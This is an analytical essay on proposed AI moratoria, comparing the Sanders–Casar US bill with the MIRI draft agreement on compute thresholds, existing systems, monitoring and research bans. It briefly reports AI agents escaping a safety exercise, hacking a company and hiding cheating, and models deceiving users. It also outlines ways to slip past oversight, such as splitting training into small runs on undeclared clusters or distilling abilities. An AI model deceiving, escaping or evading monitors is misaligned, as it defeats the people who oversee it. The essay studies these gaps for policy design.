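Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause development of "advanced AI" until a new federal department was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before they began and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. Tom's Guide adds that they would need authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying model, and that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, changed or made inoperative.

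The department that would issue permits under the US bill doesn't exist yet. Nobody could apply to develop an advanced model, however good the reason, until Congress had funded the department and its staff had written the rules. The bill's sponsors want an immediate pause, so a safety researcher with an urgent project might have nobody to ask. The MIRI draft also depends on a body that doesn't exist yet, but it describes restrictions that build up in stages.

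Individuals who violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. According to Tom's Guide, the prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. A recklessness standard protects people who could not have known that they were breaking the law, but it gives less protection to someone who knows that a model might meet a vague definition and trains it anyway.

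Neither the one-page summary nor the release of 23 September mentions an exemption for academic research, safety evaluations or products already on sale. The bill could still contain one, since the summary is short, but sponsors who wanted to reassure researchers would have had a good reason to mention it. At most, the documents describe some safety work that would continue under the department, which would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. But removing a capability usually means training the model further, so the pause would have to treat that kind of training differently from other development.

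A US law leaves alone whatever developers do in other countries, except where export controls apply to them. This is a large exclusion, and the sponsors plainly don't want it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The bill would make it US policy to seek an international ban, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without one.

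### Whether the ban could cover systems already on sale

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide reports that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both statements could be true even if the bill prohibited several existing chatbots.

A court applying the wording of 3 September to a popular chatbot would first have to decide which human to compare it with. If the standard is an ordinary adult, a leading chatbot probably meets it in many kinds of written work. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reasoning models could solve hard exam questions and that some large technology companies said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. Most adults can do neither. If the standard is the best specialist in each field, including on projects that take months, the chatbot's developer would have a much stronger defence.

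The court would then have to decide how many tasks make a broad range. The phrase "domains or tasks" favours a prosecutor, because a system could match humans at hundreds of tasks within only a few domains, such as law. The summary doesn't restrict the comparison to tasks that matter for safety. On a natural reading, "match or exceed" could therefore cover systems already on sale, and the companies that sell them would have to argue for a stricter reading. The wording of 23 September gives them a better case, because they could take any long list of domains and show that people still did better in half of them.

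A product could also be caught by the test in the one-page summary if someone could "easily" modify it to reach human level, even if its developer chose not to. Adding scaffolding can be easy, and anyone could do it with an open-weight model. The summary doesn't specify how much money, time or skill an "easy" modification may take.

The test for disempowering humanity is less likely to cover existing products. "Undermining the U.S. government" is listed as an example of disempowering humanity, so a court would probably require something on that scale, even though the phrase on its own could describe a chatbot that wrote effective propaganda.

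Existing systems are most exposed to another part of the bill. Roll Call reports that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. A system could have one of these capacities and still fall far short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues describe 2025 models as prone to lying to their users despite their developers' best efforts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating. If a capacity to deceive is enough for a ban, it is hard to think of a leading chatbot that would clearly be allowed.

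The sponsors may intend a narrower test, such as a tendency to deceive people about safety, or a capacity well beyond what current models have. Casar's examples on 23 September were AI that can develop biochemical weapons and AI that can develop new AI in place of humans. He stressed that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A ban limited to that would leave ordinary chatbots alone, but a ban on anything that can deceive would take them off the market until companies removed their ability to deceive, which developers have so far failed to do.

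### A university's medical model under both texts

Imagine a university that wants to train a medical model with 7 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, the run would take:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

Under the MIRI agreement, this training run is fifty times the largest size allowed without approval and half the size at which the coalition would prohibit it. The university could go ahead if the authorities approved, and they would monitor the run. It would almost certainly need a declared cluster as well, because at half speed the training would take about two years on 16 H100s, compared with about six and a half weeks on 256.

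The threshold applies regardless of the model's medical purpose. An official deciding on the permit could consider that purpose, but would have to look closely at what "medical" meant. A model trained only on scans would be a narrow tool. If the university trained it on text instead, medical writing alone would probably not supply 12 trillion tokens, so it would have to add a great deal of general text and would end up with a small general-purpose model with extra medical knowledge. Both versions would use the same computation and serve the same purpose, but only the second could also be used to write software or plan a fraud. A carve-out for medical technology, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty allows, would make sense for the scan reader, but a carelessly drafted one would also exempt the text-trained model.

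Under the US bill, the pause would apply to the university only if its model counted as "advanced", which the sponsors' summary and release don't define with a number. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, PauseAI's compute limit, the university's run would use a twentieth of it. If it were 10²⁶, as in the Risk Evaluation Act, the run would use a two-hundredth. In either case the pause would not apply, and the university could start at once without asking anyone.

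The university would still have to avoid the two bans. The ban on superintelligence wouldn't cover the scan reader, even if it outperformed every radiologist, because reading scans is a single domain. The text model would be weaker than the leading chatbots, so it should be allowed under that ban if they are. The ban on precursor characteristics is a bigger problem for both the university and its staff. A model trained on a large part of the biomedical literature might help somebody design a biological weapon, and like other language models it might deceive people. The university couldn't find out whether the model could do either until it had trained it, and by then it might already have developed a prohibited system.

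If the university later tripled its training data, the run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The university would then need a carve-out from the technical body under the MIRI agreement, since ordinary approval only covers runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP. It still wouldn't need to apply to anyone under a US trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP.

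## Existing systems: continued use, and when it becomes new development

Unlike the university in that example, which wanted to train something new, a hospital might only want to keep using the model it bought last year. It would expect to need no permission, and nearly everyone who proposes a moratorium would agree. It is less clear whether the hospital could also update the model, connect it to patient records, or let it work on a case for a day instead of a minute. That depends on what counts as an existing system, and proponents have written much less about this than about their promise to leave existing systems alone.

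### The reasons for leaving existing systems running

Proponents mostly argue that people rely on existing systems, that nobody can recall published weights, and that the danger will come from more capable successors.

People rely on general-purpose AI, and close to a billion use it. Companies do retire old models, but customers accept this because a better model usually replaces them. During a moratorium there would be no better replacement, so withdrawing a model would hurt users more than it does now. Scher and colleagues also think this reliance could give governments a reason to join their agreement. Countries that joined could keep using their AI chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out could not buy more.

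But the same agreement makes continued use conditional on verification. If the technical body decided it could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owners would have to power them off. Scher and colleagues expect that verification would at first require either keeping inspectors permanently on site or switching chips off until remote monitoring matures. A popular chatbot could therefore go offline in the first months because there were too few inspectors, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

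The agreement might last for decades, but AI chips typically last only a few years, so someone would have to go on making them to keep the old models running. The draft lets factories replace ageing chips and permits a "modest expansion" for approved uses, but it bans designing more efficient ones. The computing power that users share would then grow slowly and hardly get cheaper.

The argument from published weights is harder to dispute, but it applies only to open-weight models. A government could stop cloud companies from hosting these models, which would end most people's access to the larger ones, but it couldn't reach private copies. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280, enough to hold a model of about a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with that much money could run a very large open-weight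 model without declaring the cluster under the MIRI agreement, though they couldn't serve millions of customers with it.

The claim that the danger lies with future models is the weakest of the three, because it may stop being true as new models are released. In the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, the sponsors of the US bill wrote that in recent months AI models had hacked into computers, created "never-before-seen viruses" and automated research to build smarter AI. The sponsors were arguing for their bill, and the release gives no evidence for these claims. If the claims are true, though, at least some of the danger lies with models that already exist.

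### Trained, released or half-finished

In the simplest definition, an existing system is one whose model was trained before the moratorium took effect. The main alternative, used in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 FAQ, counts systems that were already on the market by then. A model that a company had finished but not released by that date would be an existing system under the first definition but not the second.

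If a moratorium exempts models according to when they were trained, a company that finished training beforehand can launch its model a year into the moratorium, and the public will see a more capable system appear during a supposed halt. If the exemption depends on the release date instead, the company must keep the model to itself. The US bill seems closer to the second rule, since Tom's Guide reports that developers would need approval before deploying a qualifying model. A company that finished training the day before the law took effect would probably still have to apply.

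However, a release test does not restrict use inside the company. A developer could keep its best model off the market and use thousands of copies for its own research. Anyone worried about superintelligence would find that more alarming than a product launch.

An unfinished training run is a harder case. Suppose a company has used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of a planned 10²⁵ when the MIRI agreement takes effect. One could argue that the model already exists, because its parameters are saved and it produces fluent text. Any further training would then count as post-training, and the company could use another 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the remainder. One could also argue that the run is new training above the prohibited scale and must stop at once. The company loses nearly all of the remaining training on either reading, which limits how much the ambiguity matters.

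The start date is a bigger problem. Governments would need months or years to negotiate a treaty, and a company that knew the date would have a strong incentive to finish its largest training run before then. Drafters could remove that incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off, such as the day the talks were announced. But then companies would have to withdraw any systems they had released in the meantime, which people might already rely on.

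Negotiators could also exempt existing models by name. Scher and colleagues mention, for another purpose, that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships to be scrapped. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The number will be higher now, but the list would still be short enough for an annex. It would settle most arguments about which models already exist, and a company with a secret model would have to declare it to get it exempted. But negotiators would fight over every entry.

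Whichever test they choose, more systems become exempt the longer the moratorium is delayed. Manheim's proposed ban would have applied from 2025 to systems larger than GPT-4, and many systems now in ordinary use exceed that size. Under his rule, each of them would have needed an international review, and some might never have been trained. A moratorium that started today and exempted existing systems would exempt them all. Someone who agreed in 2023 to keep the systems of that time has therefore not agreed to keep those of 2026, and could reasonably examine the newer systems before agreeing to exempt them too.

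### Training an old model further

Companies usually update a model after releasing it to correct errors, fix security flaws and teach it new tasks, often by changing its parameters. Treating every such change as creating a new model would limit the exclusion for existing systems to unchanged copies, which would slowly go out of date. But if no change counted, a company could train an old model into a new one and describe the work as maintenance.

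Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, any training of a model created before the agreement took effect would count as post-training, and no post-training run could use more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Post-training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from both US and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list.

The cap is lower than the limit for new models because the 50 to 100 old models counted above are already past that limit. The weights of many of them are public. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments can't feasibly stop people from using these models but can stop them from making large modifications, which need a lot of chips, so they restrict modification but not use.

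Rearranging the standard formula shows how much further training the cap allows:

training tokens ≈ 10²³ ÷ (6 × parameters)

The table applies this to some of the models discussed earlier. For Trinity Large, it counts only the 13 billion parameters used for each token.

| Model | Original training (FLOP) | Cap as a share of original training | Tokens the cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 32% | 95 billion |
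| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | 27% | 9.8 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8% | 1.3 trillion |
| Worked example (70 billion parameters) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6% | 238 billion |

Ordinary maintenance would fit easily under the cap. Even 95 billion tokens is far more text than a hospital would need to teach its model this year's treatment guidelines. The cap tightens as models get larger, presumably because the drafters worry about the largest existing models.

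The rule can restrict further training of a small model more tightly than training a new one. The owner of Qwen3-1.7B could not add 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training to it in one run, but with approval could train a new model from scratch using 9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the old model and the forbidden addition combined. Drafters could fix this by requiring a model's original and later training to total less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and by keeping the separate cap on added training only for models already above that total.

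The cap applies to a "run", but the definition of a run also leaves open whether successive runs count together. Sixteen H100s at half speed need about two weeks for 10²² FLOP, the amount that anyone may use without oversight. If each two weeks' work counted as a separate run, the owner of one undeclared cluster would pass 10²³ FLOP after about five months and could continue indefinitely. An inspector who knew about this work would no doubt call it a single run split into instalments, but because the cluster is undeclared, inspectors may not learn of it.

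A cap in FLOP also depends on the assumption that small amounts of post-training make small differences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference are a major risk to the agreement, especially since such a method could arrive with little warning. The risk is more than theoretical, because advances since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference.

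The EU's AI Act offers a comparison, though it regulates models and doesn't halt their development. Under Article 111, developers that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are exempt from the new requirements if they were on the market before those requirements began to apply, unless somebody significantly changes their design afterwards. The Act's prohibitions on practices such as social scoring apply to existing systems too.

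The EU gives existing general-purpose models time to comply but no permanent exemption. Where it considers a practice unacceptable, it bans old and new systems alike. This is hard to reconcile with the usual promise that a moratorium would leave existing systems alone. If a moratorium rests on the view that certain capabilities are unacceptable, the European precedent suggests that existing systems with those capabilities should be banned too.

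The European Commission has also had to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter example, some 21 times the MIRI cap, and about 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, almost exactly the cap. A proportional rule allows the most additional training on the largest models, which is reasonable for assigning regulatory duties but would be poorly suited to containing the most capable systems.

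### New abilities without a large training run

Some of the most useful things a company can do with an old model barely register in FLOP. Distillation is one of them. Take a student model with 70 billion parameters and 1,000 of its teacher's answers, each 10,000 tokens long:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is less than 1/2,000 of the amount the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored. The improved student model counts as new by its date, but inspectors would have no reason to look at it.

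Whether distillation matters depends on why one exempts existing systems. Someone who thinks today's level of ability is tolerable has little reason to worry about a student model that only matches its teacher. But distillation can move abilities from a closed model that a government could still switch off into an open-weight one that it could not, which would gradually take away the option of ending the exemption. A student can also become more reliable than its teacher if the developer has the teacher attempt each problem a hundred times and trains the student only on the successful attempts.

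The last case involves no training at all. The developer leaves the parameters exactly as they were and adds better prompts, tools or scaffolding, or lets the model compute for longer. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 5% of attempts, and that an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

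1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

In practice, attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller. It would still be large for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as in much of software and mathematics. A user who pays for a hundred times the computation gets results that look like they came from a different model.

Scher and colleagues exclude prompting and similar methods from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, because these don't change a model's parameters. But they write in their commentary that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on some critical test, and that the technical body should follow such progress. The article that lets this body require tests covers only models from declared training or post-training under the agreement. It therefore doesn't cover a model that nobody has trained since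 the start date, even though this is the kind of old AI they describe in the commentary.

Their commentary on research also differs from the article itself. The commentary would restrict research into better algorithms for inference as well as training, while the article lists methods for training general-purpose systems, ways to evade the limits, and chips. If a company found a much better way to run an old model, it could argue that its work was lawful, and the technical body could argue that it was not.

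The US bill from Sanders and Casar instead counts a system as superintelligent if someone could easily modify it to reach the prohibited level. This closes the gap but makes a system's legal status depend on what other people discover. A chatbot could be lawful in March and prohibited in April because a graduate student had published new scaffolding, even though the chatbot hadn't changed and its developer could have done nothing to prevent it.

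Defining an existing system by its parameters is far easier to apply than defining it as the whole product, because an inspector can check whether two files are identical. If the definition also covered the product's tools and its usual amount of computation, any improvement would need approval. A hospital would need a permit to connect its model to patient records, and regulators would spend their time on software updates. The drawback of the parameter-based definition is that the exempt model keeps getting more useful, and possibly more dangerous, as people learn how to use it.

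### When existing models do AI research

All of this assumes that running an old model is fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues said explicitly that their agreement depended on this. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their use to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Once someone had trained a model that could substantially automate AI development, they wrote, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because the model could find more efficient algorithms that made up for the restrictions on hardware. Their framework concentrates on training, and they warned that controls on inference would be more invasive.

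A year later, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research its Claude models do. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, September 2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a five-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the third level, at which the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of it had reached the top level, at which no person is involved.

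Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the company acknowledges that this kind of measurement has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators. Until they report, the rise from under 1% to 26% is better evidence that the share grew than of how much it grew, since a modest change in how one rates tasks could move many of them between "collaborates" and "leads".

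A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. Suppose that the shares measured working time and that Claude did its 26% instantly, with no supervision. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If instead Claude doubled the speed of 90% of the work, the gain would be:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.8

Neither number describes a machine that builds its successor by itself. They could be too low, because cheap labour lets a company try experiments it would otherwise skip, or too high, if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips.

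Even a moderate speedup in algorithmic research would matter under a moratorium. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the computation needed to train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fall below their limit for new training in about 15 months, or in a little over eight if algorithmic research went 1.8 times as fast. The agreement would ban such research, whoever or whatever carried it out, but existing models make the ban harder to enforce.

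Inspectors would rely largely on tracking people to enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Governments could interview them, track where they work and reward whistleblowers. Raj reports that by August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on a single internal platform at Anthropic. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because an agent is not equivalent to a researcher. But a secret project that once needed a hundred skilled people might now need ten, which would leave far fewer potential whistleblowers.

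The August 2025 assumption has therefore become hard to defend as written. Existing models contribute to AI research, at least at Anthropic, the company that has measured it. It is still uncertain whether they contribute "substantially", which would require controls on inference. Anthropic's figures can't settle this because they measure who does the work, not how much faster the results arrive. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone had to answer that question, but anyone drafting a moratorium now has to answer it, or at least write rules that would work either way.

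### Restricting use without withdrawing the system

Inspectors who only want to detect training can use some fairly crude methods. With the algorithms of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than inference did, so Scher and colleagues suggest linking chips with slow cables, which would let the chips run models but not train them. Inspectors could also watch power use and heat. None of these methods reveals what a model is working on, so inspectors would struggle to tell a chip that is helping to improve a training algorithm from one that is helping to write banking software.

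To tell these apart, somebody has to examine the requests and the answers. The MIRI agreement lets inspectors ask operators to declare what their chips are doing, and lets them rerun some of the work to check. Checking training this way means inspecting one company's code and data, but checking inference would mean storing the conversations of ordinary customers, including patients and lawyers, and showing some of them to inspectors from a rival country. Automated filters could reduce how much people had to read, but someone would still have to decide what the filters searched for.

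An automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's own agents before they carry it out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person, according to Mint. Business Today gives the flagged share as one to two per 1,000, which implies that the system reviews between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week.

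So a company can check every action of a very large number of agents, usually within seconds. This is encouraging for supporters of monitoring, but monitoring is easy in this case because Anthropic owns the agents, has no customers' privacy to protect and is looking for misbehaviour. Under a moratorium, the forbidden activity would be the research that these agents are there to do, and the company might want to hide it. An outside inspector would therefore have to verify that the company's monitor was running, that it covered every chip and that nobody had changed what it looked for.

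Military and intelligence facilities would be harder still to monitor. The MIRI agreement allows for less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites, since few governments would join otherwise. Automated checks on the hardware might be enough for training, but for inference the content matters, and that is what an intelligence agency would be least willing to show. Scher and colleagues say they don't know how difficult it would be to monitor inference, and that it might become impossible as capabilities advance.

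Supporters of the exclusion can reply that governments could restrict how a system is used without withdrawing it. A government could require developers to refuse requests for help with frontier AI research, to verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computation, or to limit how many agents one customer may run at once. A limit on agents is attractive because developers wouldn't have to judge the content of requests. A limit of 50 would seldom affect a doctor or a programmer, but it would immediately constrain someone trying to replace a research department. Because a customer could open many accounts, the limit would work only together with identity checks.

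Such rules restrict one use of a system but leave the system available. Casar's promise to halt AI's capacity to develop new AI, made in the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, is more drastic. That capacity is largely the ability to write and test software, so removing it would ruin one of the main things people use these models for. If Casar's words reflect the bill's text, the safest course for a company might be to withdraw the model. If the bill bans only the use, the company could keep selling the model as a programming tool and block requests to improve AI models, though many of those requests would look like ordinary programming.

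The reply works best for closed models, because every request passes through the developer's machines. Open-weight models on private hardware would escape all of these rules. A rule about training would still let companies publish the weights of an existing closed model after the moratorium began, because publication involves no training. Governments could then no longer supervise the model or, if necessary, switch it off. A moratorium that left existing systems in use on condition of monitoring would therefore have to forbid their owners to publish the weights.

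## Academic research with current models

A ban on publishing weights would affect universities quickly. Researchers need a model's parameters to study its internals, so unless a company gives them access, they can only study open-weight models this way. Under such a ban, academics could keep examining models whose weights were published before the moratorium, but not closed models, which are often the best.

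Some academics study AI models, for example by testing how well a model does arithmetic or tracing how it does so. Others apply models to their own field, as in the 3D printing study *AdditiveLLM*. Still others try to improve how developers train models, by designing a better optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to adjust each parameter) or finding out which data a model learns most from.

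The usual assurance that academics may keep working with current models covers studying and applying them. This work produces findings or tools, and usually does little to improve the next general-purpose model. Research on training methods produces methods for building future models, and may need an existing model only as a baseline to improve on. Manheim's assurance doesn't extend to publishing such methods, and PauseAI has suggested that governments may have to restrict their publication.

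A project that begins as a study of a model can end up improving how models are trained. Suppose a linguist studies how a model splits Finnish words into tokens and discovers that a different way of splitting them would let it learn Finnish from half as much text. Scher and colleagues include tokenizer methods and data curation among the methods used to create frontier models, so she might not know which rules applied to her until she had her result.

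### What a university could do without permission

The MIRI draft leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP alone and doesn't monitor clusters of up to 16 H100s. To show how the two limits fit together, Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the timings given earlier, so the cluster performs:

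16 × 0.5 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that speed it reaches 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days. It takes about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the coalition would allow for a new model. Using 8-bit numbers saves time but doesn't raise the limit, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

The table gives some typical projects. The last is the university's medical model from the earlier example.

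| Project | Computation (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a 70-billion-parameter model over 1 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 hours | Not needed, since this isn't training |
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 minutes | Not needed |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 4.4 days | Not needed |
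| Train a 7-billion-parameter medical model on 12 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ | 1 year | Needed |

People who study or apply existing models would rarely come near the limits. Those who work on training methods would reach them sooner, partly because the draft's definition of a training run includes large searches for the best training settings. A group that tried 200 settings at 10²⁰ FLOP each would use 2 × 10²² FLOP in total and would need approval, even though each trial would take less than two hours.

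The limit on chips could affect a whole campus. In their draft, Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare their clusters, including every supercomputer and any three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. Two departments that shared a building could pass the limit without knowing about each other's servers. Universities might have to move their chips into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely, as many researchers who rent cloud computing already do. The draft would also allow the limit to be lowered to eight H100s, the number Scher (2025) gave in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a few months before the draft was published.

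For training runs above 10²² FLOP, a university would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data, which for a medical model could include patient records. The rules on inspectors and approved methods would be the same as for post-training, so nobody could test a new training method at this scale until the technical body had added it to the approved list.

### Why a limit on computation is not enough

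Researchers can find better training methods with little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing resources needed to develop each one. He found that developers could still have made half of them under either a cap of eight H100s, which is half the cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, or a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2. He concluded that limits on computation alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

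The count gives all 36 improvements equal weight, and the half that needed few resources may have contributed much less than half of the gain. A company probably also had to show that some of these ideas worked in a large model. Barnett found that among the improvements that took significant resources, requirements doubled each year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time. Even so, a university laboratory with one good server could do some of the work that is most important for a moratorium to stop.

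*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some advances improve models even when little computation is used. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which came close to frontier performance despite its developers' hardware constraints.

This is why Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as training. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after *t* years produces a model as capable as one that would take this much today:

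equivalent computation today = 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ

The threefold yearly fall mentioned earlier, estimated by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, makes *g* about 3. After two years, the largest permitted run would then match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. Later estimates may be much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from 3 to 60, citing the 2024 estimate and two newer works. The table shows both ends of this range and an illustrative value of 10. The last column gives the time until a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could match a run of 10²⁴ today.

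| Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP would match after two years | Time until 10²² FLOP matches 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

The range is too wide to predict how long a given threshold would last. All these rates also describe a period when companies could test ideas on ever larger clusters, so progress would probably slow under a cap, particularly for methods that help only at large scale. But even the slowest rate in the table would leave the thresholds badly out of date within a few years, and progress isn't always gradual. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

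How much research a moratorium can leave alone therefore depends on how long it lasts. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. In six months, the computation needed to train a model of a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the lowest rate and 7.7 at the highest. Without restricting research, the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause could have worked despite the smaller fall, and perhaps even the larger one, but a moratorium lasting decades could not work at either rate. If the computation needed fell threefold a year for ten years, 16 H100s could train the equivalent of a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in about 18 minutes. The trend might well stop long before then, but a treaty shouldn't depend on that.

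Mistakes here are also hard to correct. A government can lower a threshold or confiscate chips, but it can't make people forget a published method. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes:

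- better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed;
- methods for training a model across scattered sites, or for getting around the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications would remain lawful as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The draft encourages such research, including work on drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Most academics who apply AI to their own subject could therefore carry on. Most who study existing models could too, because a study that only describes a model doesn't make AI more capable.

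A division of the technical body would classify all restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Banned research would have to stop. The article has no test for distinguishing the two, though researchers could ask the division for a ruling. A ruling might not last, because the technical body's head could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days if he or she saw a security risk, and the Executive Council could then make the change permanent. The article makes no provision for work already under way, so a doctoral student could lose a thesis topic in the third year.

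The words "significantly" and "dramatically" seem to exempt modest improvements, such as a method that saves 5% of the computation. But 22 such methods, if their savings combined, would cut the total to less than a third, as much as a year of progress at the threefold rate. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe a broader ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. That would also stop the small improvements, and with them much of academic machine learning. They would also allow the restrictions to be extended to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They mention connectomics, the branch of neuroscience that maps connections in the brain.

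Participating states could not support banned research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, activities that make up most of a university's work. It is unclear how much of the curriculum this would remove. Existing methods are not "improvements", so a lecturer could presumably still explain how the Transformer works. A seminar on designing something better would be harder to defend, even if no one in it used a computer.

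Under Article IX, each country would assign an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. A linguist who found a better way to split Finnish words, for example, might have to report the method and keep it to herself. Interviews and employment checks would cover people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked close to them. American and Chinese auditors could also be embedded in organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from restricted research.

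About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, according to Scher and colleagues. That is probably a better guide to the number of people involved in academic research than the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies. If each interviewer saw one person per working day, about 320 interviewers could see all 70,000 in a year of 220 working days. Governments could easily afford that. Learning anything from the interviews would be harder, since a theorist can work out a better algorithm on paper and leave nothing for an inspector to find.

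Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. The draft also suggests paying people to stay out of restricted work, as the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. New grants might do more than interviews to keep academics from continuing research that had become illegal.

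### The academic-freedom objection

Many academics would object to these restrictions on principle, because free inquiry depends on people being able to follow an idea without a government first deciding where it may lead. A ban would also deter work near its boundary, because few researchers would risk prosecution to find out whether their project was legal. Scher reports that people often tell him governments could never ban AI research.

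He answers that the idea is "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict research on weapons and the export of some technical information. In the published draft, Scher and colleagues are more apologetic. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that any plan to prevent superintelligence has to stop the research that leads to it. They hope the restrictions would barely affect other fields, but admit that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI.

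The closest precedent for a ban on ideas is the "born secret" doctrine. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until officials release it, even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Applied to AI, the doctrine would make a student's new training method secret before she had told anyone about it.

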